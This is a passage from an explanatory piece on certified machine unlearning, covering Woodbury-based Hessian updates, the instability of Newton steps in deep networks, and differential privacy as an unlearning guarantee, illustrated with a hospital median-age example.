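The saved matrix includes the forget images' contribution, so *WIN-U* removes it using the Woodbury identity, a formula for updating the inverse of a matrix after a small change. In the one-weight example, the total curvature is 10 and the forget image contributes 1. From the saved inverse, 1/10, the formula gives

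1/10 + (1/10)² / (1 − 1/10) = 1/9

which is the inverse of the retained curvature. With many weights, this requires inverting only a small matrix whose size depends on the forget set. SCAR's saved class statistics get no such correction.

For linear models, the update gives exactly the same solution as retraining. For other models, it is an approximation near the original weights, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim an (ε, δ) certificate for it. They report better forgetting and accuracy than existing methods on image and language tasks, and more resistance to relearning.

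Saving the curvature would also help Basaran's certificate. With the exact Hessian, the term that depends on the surrogate distance disappears, and the noise falls to the values in the first row of the earlier table. The obstacle is the Hessian's size, which is about 105 megabytes for a linear classifier with 5,120 weights but would be about 500 terabytes for a full Hessian of ResNet-18's 11 million weights. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, describe such matrix operations as extremely demanding and try to avoid them.

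In deep networks, the Newton step can damage the model. *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* attributes this to degenerate Hessians, which have almost no curvature in some directions. Dividing a gradient of 0.1 by a curvature of 0.001 gives a step of 100. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024), two standard ways of handling such directions lowered a small network's accuracy on retained clothing images from 88.9% to below 10%. Removing a class adds another difficulty because it makes the retained data systematically different from the original data. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies this shift as a reason Newton-based certificates fail.

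### A guarantee from private training

Differential privacy can certify unlearning without a retain set, surrogates or saved curvature, but the engineer has to plan for it before training. It adds enough noise during training that the resulting model would be almost equally probable with or without any single example. Such a model already satisfies the definition of certified unlearning for one deletion, as Heinzler and colleagues explain, so the engineer can leave it unchanged. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of deletions, so an ε of 1 for one image becomes 100 for a hundred images. This makes the method unsuitable for removing a whole class. It also tends to lower accuracy considerably, because the noise must be sufficient for the worst possible training set.

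Leaving the model unchanged also avoids a privacy risk. When a company publishes a new model after each deletion, anyone who kept the old one can compare the two and may recover information about the deleted data.

Heinzler and colleagues also show that an engineer who has the retain set can add much less noise. Suppose a hospital publishes the median age of its patients, and ages can range from 0 to 100. For some sets of patients, adding or removing two people could move the median by 100 years, and differential privacy must allow for that. But if the retained patients nearest the median are 39, 40 and 41, any two deleted patients can have shifted it by at most one year. Certified unlearning has to hide only the deleted patients, so the hospital can add a hundredth of the noise. It needs the retained ages to calculate that one-year limit.
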